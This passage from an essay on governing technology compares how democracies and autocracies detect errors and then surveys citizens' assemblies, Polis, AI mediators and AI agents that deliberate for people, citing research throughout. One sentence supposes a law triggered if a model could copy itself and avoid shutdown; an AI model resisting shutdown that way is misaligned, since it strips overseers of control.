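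Most of these changes helped companies. Law firms write such summaries for business clients, so they may have left out changes that helped other people. But a user who liked the limit on profiling had no opposition party to complain to, and the requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" remained. The consultation probably revealed mistakes that mattered to developers, but it is much less clear that it could have revealed mistakes that embarrassed the government.

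### Famine and the free press

The main argument against suppressing dissent is that the government stops hearing about its own errors. The economist Amartya Sen (1999) gives the best-known version in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, where he claims that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. India's last famine, in his account, was in 1943, under British rule. In China, by contrast, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, and the government left the policies responsible in place for three years.

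Rulers don't starve in a famine, so without elections they may suffer no consequences from one. They may also not know how bad it is. In China, local officials reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, who then took grain that villages needed. Mao later said, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below," in a speech quoted in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003).

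Myhrvold-Hanssen accepts much of this but thinks the rule has exceptions. During a drought in the Indian state of Bihar, registered deaths in 1967 were 34% higher than in 1968. In the worst-hit areas, labourers ate about 1,210 calories a day, while farmers with their own land ate 1,840. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press when a severe famine struck its south in 1986–89, but southerners had too few seats in the assembly and the newspapers largely ignored them. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 are also disputed. Bihar fits the rule if it is counted as a near miss, but Sudan is harder to reconcile with it and suggests that a free press mainly protects the people it writes about.

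Evidence from within India supports the mechanism, though not the rule. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess studied 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When harvests failed or floods destroyed crops, state governments did more to help where more people read newspapers. The Communication Initiative reports that 1% higher circulation was associated with 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more spending on disaster relief. States with many readers differ in other ways, and Kerala, which had the highest circulation, was also unusually literate. But all 16 states had elections and the same national constitution, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that make India and China hard to compare.

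India did much worse than China on ordinary, year-round hunger. In HuffPost's *Amartya Sen*, Sen praises Chinese leaders' commitment to ending hunger and illiteracy and complains that Indian public debate gives far more attention to the middle classes than to the poor. In the mid-1980s about 12 in every thousand Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every thousand Chinese. In a population of 780 million, that difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year, which every eight years added up to more deaths than China's famine had caused.

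Sen calls famine the easiest case for his argument, because a government that tries to prevent one usually can. Like a famine, a reactor accident is sudden and easy to report. Leaded petrol and smoke from coal plants are more like chronic hunger, and a free press may ignore them for decades.

### Warnings that officials kept to themselves

The Soviet government had at least two warnings before a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. In 1975, a reactor of the same type near Leningrad partly melted down, and the authorities kept the accident secret. In 1983, engineers testing another reactor of that type in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood this, and they pressed the shutdown button seconds before the explosion.

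The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident on the evening of 28 April 1986, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Meanwhile, children nearby were drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, many of them because of that milk.

Warnings also fail to reach the right people in democracies. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a similar valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the manufacturer failed to pass on its engineers' concerns. But an American commission made that failure public within seven months of the accident. Soviet officials at first blamed Chernobyl's operators, and the full details of the reactor's faulty design became public only in the early 1990s.

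On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates about patients who seemed to have SARS. City officials announced a cluster of pneumonia cases the next day, but the police reprimanded Li for spreading false statements, and the authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was passing between people. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2020) that acting a week earlier would have reduced cases in China by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. Doctors need time to recognise a new disease, so censorship did not cause all of that delay.

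China then acted more forcefully than most democracies could, sealing off a city of 11 million and ending the first wave within about two months. But it kept its "zero-COVID" policy for almost three years. It dropped the policy abruptly in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, while many old people still lacked booster shots. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths over the next two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Even so, China probably lost fewer people per head than the United States did. The government was very good at securing compliance but much worse at detecting the policy's harm and revising it.

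### What Chinese officials let people say

Chinese leaders know that they need bad news, and they let people publish quite a lot of it. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Posts that attacked the state, its leaders or its policies, even viciously, were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors targeted posts connected with collective action, such as a protest.

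Figures summarised by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, show that censors removed more posts than usual when people suddenly began discussing an event that might lead to collective action. The share removed was on average 27 percentage points above the usual level for the topic. For sudden discussions of policy, it was 1 point below. Censors removed about 80% of posts about collective action, whether the writer supported or criticised the government, and about 10% of posts on other topics. A post accusing the mayor of poisoning the river would therefore probably stay up, but one inviting everyone to gather on Saturday would probably be removed, even if it praised him.

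This policy gives officials plenty of cheap complaints but keeps them from seeing the crowd at the bridge, which would have told them more.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) dispute how tolerant the censors were in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. They point out that the government had invited comments on some of the policies people were criticising. When they account for this, censors do seem to target criticism. The posts also date from before Xi Jinping came to power and tightened control of the internet. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of what Chinese censors feared most than of their leaving critics alone.

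County officials fear collective action too. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request on the government web forums of 2,103 counties. In it, a fictitious man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and asked for help getting a minimum-income benefit. The researchers randomly added one of three sentences to some of the requests.

| What the man added | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
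|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| He and others in the same position would see what they could do together | 42% | 32% |
| He would report the problem to higher officials | 40% | 26% |
| He was a loyal, long-standing party member | 36% | 25% |

Chance could explain the increases for the loyal party member and the increase in public replies to the man who threatened to go to higher officials. The threat of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design expected it to have no effect. Chen and colleagues measured only whether officials answered, so nobody knows whether a real applicant would have got the money.

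Officials who heard that other people shared the applicant's problem tended to answer publicly. Officials who feared a report to their superiors often answered in private, perhaps to stop the bad news from spreading. If so, the threat of a report helps the applicant but leaves the superiors knowing less about their counties. Officials also reply partly because they believe people could act together, so they would have less reason to answer anybody if censors made that impossible.

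### When the technology weakens the feedback

Facial recognition can make it harder for people to act together. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) linked news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China to almost three million government contracts and the records of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture (a unit between a county and a province), its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more cameras, and a year later they were hiring fewer police.

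It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because agencies buy most where they expect it. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that made unrest more likely. Where agencies had one standard deviation more of the technology, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also built up cameras, the effect fell by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the results probably don't just reflect better local government. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, though, and barely distinguishable from zero in some versions of the analysis.

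Fewer protests don't necessarily mean fewer grievances. If cameras scare away half the protesters, an official who forgets about the cameras will misread a small crowd, just as she would in a district where people can't afford to protest. Even if she adjusts for the cameras perfectly, the crowd gives her less evidence about whether there is harm, and footage of who attended doesn't make up for the loss. In the earlier example of the contaminated water, a crowd of 20 would raise her estimate of the chance of harm from 30% to 95%. If cameras halved turnout whether or not there was harm, a crowd of 10 would raise it only to 75%.

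In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest therefore leads to purchases that help firms improve the technology, and the improved technology makes later protests harder to hold. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that this loop is the main source of China's stability or of its success in AI.

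They compare it with Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments also supported research that made them stronger. But the Soviet government suppressed genetics in 1948 because Stalin favoured Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it, and biologists who disagreed lost their jobs. Soviet biology took decades to recover. A rocket's failure to fly is obvious even when nobody may criticise its designer, but a bad theory of heredity can survive for years if nobody may dispute the harvest figures.

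### What comparing countries can show

Sen warns against judging political systems by a few striking countries. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore, argued that undemocratic governments are better at economic development. Singapore and China grew very fast, but so did Botswana, which was a democracy. The broader studies available to Sen in 1999 found no clear relation between democracy and growth. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues later estimated, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run.

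Democracies also tend to be richer, so they can spend more on laboratories and inspectors. Suppose that rich countries detect a new hazard within a year 80% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time, whatever their politics. If eight of ten democracies are rich but only two of ten autocracies are, the democracies will detect 72% of hazards within a year and the autocracies 48%. A researcher who ignored wealth would wrongly attribute this 24-point difference to free speech.

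Secrecy biases the comparison the other way, because a government that hides its accidents appears to have had fewer of them. The world might have learned of Chernobyl even later if the wind had blown in another direction in April 1986. The choice of countries also matters. China is an unusually capable autocracy and the United States has an unusual number of veto points, so comparing North Korea with Norway would give a very different impression.

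The studies of Indian states and Chinese counties avoid most of these problems by comparing places under the same national government. They give good evidence that officials respond to newspapers and to the threat of protest, but they can't show how China would have governed AI or handled a new virus with a free press.

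## Ways to decide while people still disagree

A democracy that wants to act faster than Colorado did doesn't have to silence anyone. It can change how it reaches decisions, so that opponents get a usable result without first having to agree. The main designs help with different parts of the capacity to govern:

| Design | What it mainly helps with |
|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly tied to a vote | Choosing a rule that people accept |
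| Company forum | Detecting what users will object to |
| Lasting organisations of affected people | Detecting harm and keeping bargains |
| Software that looks for agreement across groups | Choosing a rule that several camps accept |
| AI mediators and agents | Deciding in time when many people want a say |
| Rights and money to contest decisions | Detecting harm and revising rules |
| Expiry dates | Revising rules |
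| Rules triggered by agreed evidence | Deciding in time |
| Agreement on a rule but not on the reasons | Deciding in time and securing compliance |

### Ireland's assembly and referendum

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot study an issue over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland used one to break a long deadlock over abortion, which its constitution had banned in almost all cases since 1983. *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) reports that a market research company recruited the 99 people door to door. A Supreme Court judge chaired the meetings, where members sat at tables of seven or eight with a trained facilitator and changed tables after each weekend. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners and women who described their own experiences.

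After five weekends, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee reviewed their report, and the government called a referendum for May 2018. According to the Council of Europe, voters chose to remove the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%.

Ireland's citizens' assembly voted on what abortion law should allow, while the public voted on whether parliament could change the law at all, so the match between the two votes is less striking than I-CONnect's *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland* suggests. Polls had also shown strong support for reform beforehand, so the assembly probably didn't persuade the country. It did give nervous politicians a detailed proposal that they didn't have to write themselves. The Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum* notes that the committee wanted simply to delete the ban, but the government's bill followed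 the assembly's recommendation to replace it with new wording.

The assembly had less influence on other subjects. It spent nine and a half days on abortion, four on climate change and one on fixed-term parliaments. The government had promised to respond to every recommendation, but by October 2018 it had not responded on three of the five topics. Members received no pay, and so many left that 152 people served in total. Only 73 attended the last meeting.

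A later assembly on gender equality led to two referendums in March 2024, and voters rejected both amendments. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that 67.7% opposed a wider definition of the family and 73.9% opposed new wording on care. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the assembly wanted the state to do more to support care in families and in wider society, but the government's amendment covered only care within the family. Mary Lou McDonald, the opposition leader, told VOA that there was little point in having an assembly if the government ignored it. The narrower wording on care can't explain both defeats, though, because the assembly had also recommended protecting families not based on marriage.

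### France's 149 proposals

France gave its Citizens' Convention for the Climate a much broader task. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They approved 149, and he committed to 146, according to *Deliberating on Climate Action*. One of the three he rejected would have lowered the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h.

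Assessments of how much he delivered differ. Natura Sciences reported that in early 2021 the government counted 75 measures in force and 71 on the way, which together make up all 146. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that 20% of the recommendations had taken effect and another 51% had taken effect in modified form. The remaining 29%, about 43 of the 149, had no result.

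A proposal described as "modified" can differ greatly from the original. The convention wanted to ban advertising in every medium for the most polluting products. The 2021 climate law established that the state may ban advertising because of a product's carbon impact, but Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) rates the proposal as only very partially implemented. The government also dropped a planned referendum on putting the climate into the constitution, and Verfassungsblog reports criticism that the law discarded or weakened many proposals. A review published by Vie publique (2024) found that the government was carrying out the law more slowly than planned.

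Averchenkova and her co-authors still think the convention had more influence than people generally assume. It put some ideas on the political agenda for the first time. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals than to vague ones.

The difference from Ireland probably has more to do with what happened after the assemblies than during them. Ireland's constitution requires a referendum for any amendment, so voters would decide on any change the government proposed. In France, ministries and parliament could trim each of the 149 proposals separately, and only a president's promise protected them. The French organisers had also stressed consensus so strongly that they left little room for dissent, according to *Deliberating on Climate Action*. This made it harder for the government to tell which measures would meet resistance outside the assembly.

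Paris has since tried to involve citizens in writing legislation as well as recommending it. Its permanent citizens' assembly began with 43 ideas about homelessness. Members then met politicians and civil servants three times to combine and redraft the ideas, and helped decide which to cut. They unanimously approved a bill with 20 measures, which the city council adopted in July 2024. This account comes from Claudia Chwalisz in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues). She is not a neutral judge, because she runs DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies.

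### Forums that AI companies run

AI companies have borrowed the method. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum held in November 2025 with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. At the forum, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action.

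That advice is useful to a product designer, but it doesn't bind anyone. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* also objects that the companies choose the questions and often leave out important ones. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) supports this with interviews with AI practitioners, which suggest that companies tend to consult people quickly on narrow points instead of asking them to help define the problem. For example, a forum might discuss when an agent should ask permission but not whether the company should release the agent.

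When a company asks the public to propose rules, it may adopt few of them. In a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for its Claude models and voted on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from them, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

A government can sponsor the discussion instead, as Belgium did in 2024 with a panel of 60 residents who discussed AI. That panel was also advisory. An independent body could choose the questions, and the sponsor could promise to answer each recommendation publicly, but Ireland's government made that promise and didn't keep it.

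### The case for lasting organisations

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object more broadly to mini-publics, whoever sponsors them. They argue that mini-publics appeal to people who would like democracy without politics. In a mini-public, randomly selected strangers are asked to reason about the common good, whereas in ordinary politics organised groups compete for power. Losers in ordinary politics accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time, but a temporary assembly breaks up before its members have to keep a bargain with each other.

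Farrell and Han prefer lasting publics, such as the one that formed around the kidney algorithm. Their other example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers, Black barbershops and about 500 childcare centres. Its organisers meet for four hours every other Monday. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim and barbershop members supported the ruling. The groups negotiated and stayed together. The next year they helped to pass a large package of social legislation, even though their allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

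One well-chosen success doesn't show that such coalitions usually hold together, and Farrell and Han acknowledge that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. They also treat France's convention as an apparent failure, which seems too harsh given how many of its proposals took effect in some form. But they are right that it lacked an organised group of voters who would punish a minister for weakening the advertising ban.

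The two approaches can work together, and Farrell and Han accept that citizens' juries can play a supporting role. In Ireland, campaigners who had pressed for reform for years gave evidence to the assembly. It settled on terms that many undecided people could accept, and the campaigners then canvassed for votes. A lasting organisation can also object if the rule works badly years later, after the assembly has disbanded.

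### Looking for agreement across groups

In 2015 Taiwan had to decide how to regulate Uber, and taxi drivers wanted the government to stop the service. vTaiwan, a consultation project run by volunteer programmers and officials, put the question to the public through a program called Polis. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, so they can't quarrel there. The software groups people who vote alike and shows everyone a map of the groups.

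Two camps soon appeared, one for Uber and one against. People who wanted more support then began writing statements that the other camp could accept. Almost everyone agreed with several of these, for instance that private cars carrying passengers should be registered and that drivers should be free to work for several platforms.

It matters how the software scores statements. Suppose 100 people form a group of 80 and a group of 20, and they vote on two statements:

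| Statement | Support in group of 80 | Support in group of 20 | Total votes | Approval rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (72 people) | 10% (2 people) | 74 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| B | 65% (52 people) | 65% (13 people) | 65 | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

Statement A wins an ordinary count, but B wins when the rates are multiplied, because low support in either group lowers the whole score. Polis uses a version of the second method that first adds one imaginary vote for and one against in each group, so that a tiny group can't produce an extreme score. With those votes added, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.41.

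Multiplying gives each member of the smaller group about four times as much influence. This seems fair if the 20 live beside a planned data centre and the 80 live across town, but less fair if the 20 own taxi companies and want to keep out competitors. The formula gives the 20 the same extra influence in both cases. It also favours vague statements. If 95% of each group agree that "the rules should be fair", that statement scores 0.90 and beats B, although it settles nothing. And if five people vote differently from everyone else but are too few for the software to treat as a group, the formula doesn't protect them.

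Taiwan's government used the points of agreement in new rules for app-based taxi services, but the conflict continued. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later using licensed rental companies. By 2019, its drivers were protesting against new restrictions. The government had no duty to follow vTaiwan's results in later disputes, so Polis is more useful for finding a rule that both camps can accept than for getting it adopted.

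### AI as a mediator

Polis can only choose among statements that participants have written. In 2024 a team led by Michael Henry Tessler at Google DeepMind published a system that writes new ones, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
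3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement.
5. The language model revises it, and members choose among the new versions.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views on the questions tended to move closer together. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms but still followed the majority. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants paid a bonus, so we can infer little about how the machine compares with professional mediators.

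Convergence may also be the wrong goal. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026) point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to a confident machine.

According to *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), Tessler's team was by 2026 presenting AI mediation as a way to handle James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that it is hard to have mass participation, equality and good deliberation all at once. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but little discussion, while a Deliberative Poll lets a fair sample of people discuss an issue well but leaves out almost everyone else. AI can ease the problem by summarising thousands of opinions, but people's attention remains the limit because they still have to read, write and come back.

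Far more people will discuss politics with an ordinary chatbot than with a specialised mediator. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such chats change minds in the way organised deliberation does. The study assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed a set of proposals drawn from 65 used in four Deliberative Polls, and the rest discussed travel.

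The political chats lasted ten minutes on average. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the Deliberative Polls, which did not happen among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the Deliberative Polls, grew by a negligible 0.03 after the chats.

This is mildly reassuring about the direction of the models' influence. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts don't prove similar reasoning, and that developers shouldn't train models to score well on the comparison. The similarity among the six models is also a reason for caution, because if they share a mistake, they will all push millions of people towards it.

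### Agents that deliberate for people

If attention is the limit, people could send an AI to argue for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help divide budgets for AI safety in three ways. They rated their satisfaction out of 10:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
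| Sending an agent that had interviewed them | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single AI, which decided alone | 6.1 |

None of these methods involved talking to other people. Asked to compare their agent with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly.

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people. Agents got results closer to their clients' wishes when their clients told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, when they spoke later, and when they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four rival models. Anyone could therefore gain an advantage like that of the loudest person in a human meeting by adding a line to the instructions, or perhaps by paying for a better model. About 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

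Agents may also fail to say what is distinctive about the people they represent. Low and colleagues run a public website where agents join debates for their users. They measured how alike the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while opinions based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews. Agents that knew more about their users didn't give more distinctive opinions. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", so an official who counted them as 54 independent citizens would be misled.

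Minorities have the most to lose from this. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support AI-assisted deliberation but note that minority views are often under-represented in both training data and AI summaries. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, describe a global climate assembly whose selection algorithm left out people from Pacific island states, among the places most exposed to climate change. The organisers wanted the selection to be fair and may have met their statistical target, but that target depended on someone's choice of which kinds of fairness to count.

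People's judgment may also suffer, since an agent can win an argument without its user learning anything. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent took their place. The difference was small, but these participants had just spent time on an interview about the subject, which someone whose agent works from an old profile would not have done. Ohren and colleagues suggest building in "meaningful frictions", interruptions that slow people down and invite them to question the software's output. They have tried the idea in only four workshops.

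Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali go further in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), arguing that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but welcomed in the wider public debate, where people look for information and form groups. One of their reasons is that taking part in a fair procedure has value even when a machine could predict the outcome. On this view, a council could use AI to translate and summarise 10,000 comments on a reactor, as long as people could check the summary and only elected members voted.

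### Contesting a decision afterwards

Governments and companies will sometimes be wrong however they decide, and the people they overlooked need a way to say so. European law lets people ask for a human review of certain automated decisions about them, and Colorado's new AI law includes a similar right. Such rights can correct one refused loan, but they do less to fix a faulty system that refuses thousands.

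Cohen and Suzor want groups to be able to challenge how companies develop and use AI. They set out three conditions: people must be able to organise, power must be divided so that someone other than the decision-maker can judge complaints, and challengers need information that doesn't come from the company.

A Dutch case shows why all three matter. The government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from several agencies and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system, partly because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how it worked. A single benefit claimant could not easily have discovered the problem or paid for the case.

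Public money can help people who couldn't otherwise afford a challenge, and attaching the right conditions can discourage challenges meant only to cause delay. California's utilities regulator can order a utility to pay the costs of consumer groups that contributed substantially to a decision, so a group that only repeats objections should get nothing. Customers ultimately fund these payments through their bills. A similar fund would let tenants hire an engineer to check a claim about how a data centre will affect electricity prices.

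In the 1970s, before Canada's government decided on a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, it funded Indigenous and environmental challengers to prepare evidence. Thomas Berger, the judge in charge of the inquiry, recommended a ten-year delay so that the government could first settle land claims. This was slow, but the delay had a stated purpose and a time limit.

### Rules that expire and rules that wait

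An expiry date makes a rule easier for opponents to accept, because they know they will get another chance to contest it. The draft bill in Congress, for example, would override state AI laws for three years. An expiry date also reverses the effect of veto points, because the rule's supporters must get past them to renew it.

An expiry date can end good rules as well as bad ones. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years because Congress did not renew it. Rules with rich supporters are more likely to survive. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban, and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date therefore works best with a duty to collect evidence and a short automatic extension while legislators consider that evidence.

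A triggered rule, which takes effect only if a specified event happens, can help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Suppose a strict testing law would cost $100 million. A sceptic who thinks AI systems will never be dangerous enough to need it votes against it. But suppose the law would apply only if independent evaluators found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of that, the expected cost falls to $5 million by her estimate. Her opponent, who puts the chance at 60%, gets protection in the cases that worry him most. Neither has to change the other's mind, which is useful because the forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks hardly changed each other's estimates of catastrophe.

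A trigger requires a trustworthy measurement and somebody who will act on it. In March 2021 Germany's federal and state leaders agreed to tighten COVID-19 restrictions wherever weekly infections passed 100 per 100,000 people. Some states then failed to apply the agreement consistently. In April parliament made the restrictions automatic after three days above the limit, under a law that expired at the end of June. The automatic version was harder to evade. However, infections are much easier to count than dangerous abilities in an AI model. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as one trigger for extra duties. Computation is easy to measure, but developers who find more efficient methods can build an equally capable model without reaching the limit. A trigger can also come too late if harm occurs before there is evidence of it.

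### Agreeing on the rule but not on the reasons

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also worked on the Colorado experiment on group polarisation, described "incompletely theorized agreements". In these, people accept the same rule for different reasons without settling their deeper disagreements. One person may want to protect a rare species because God made it, another because it might yield a medicine, and a third because tourists like it. All three can vote for the same law. Judges on the same court often do something similar when they agree on who should win a case but not on a general theory of justice.

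A rule that companies must explain why their software rejected a job applicant could attract the same mixture of supporters. A civil rights lawyer may think people have a right to reasons, and an engineer may expect the explanations to expose faulty software. An employer may prefer this rule to an expensive yearly audit. None of them has to admit that the others were right, so they can agree sooner and are less likely to feel defeated.

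People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Cohen and Suzor observe that companies and governments both promise AI in the "public interest", a phrase that hides their disagreement about what it means. Such a promise is easy to sign but contains nothing an inspector can enforce. For governing a technology, it is usually more useful to agree on a specific requirement, such as what explanation an applicant must receive within 30 days.

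Such an agreement is weak when circumstances change. If hiring software became almost free of errors, the engineer might want to repeal the rule, while the lawyer would want to keep it because her reason had nothing to do with errors. A regulator applying the rule to a new kind of system would have no shared purpose to guide her. Sunstein also didn't claim that such agreements are always just. The employer, the engineer and the lawyer could all be content with a rule that does nothing for people who never learn that a job was open.
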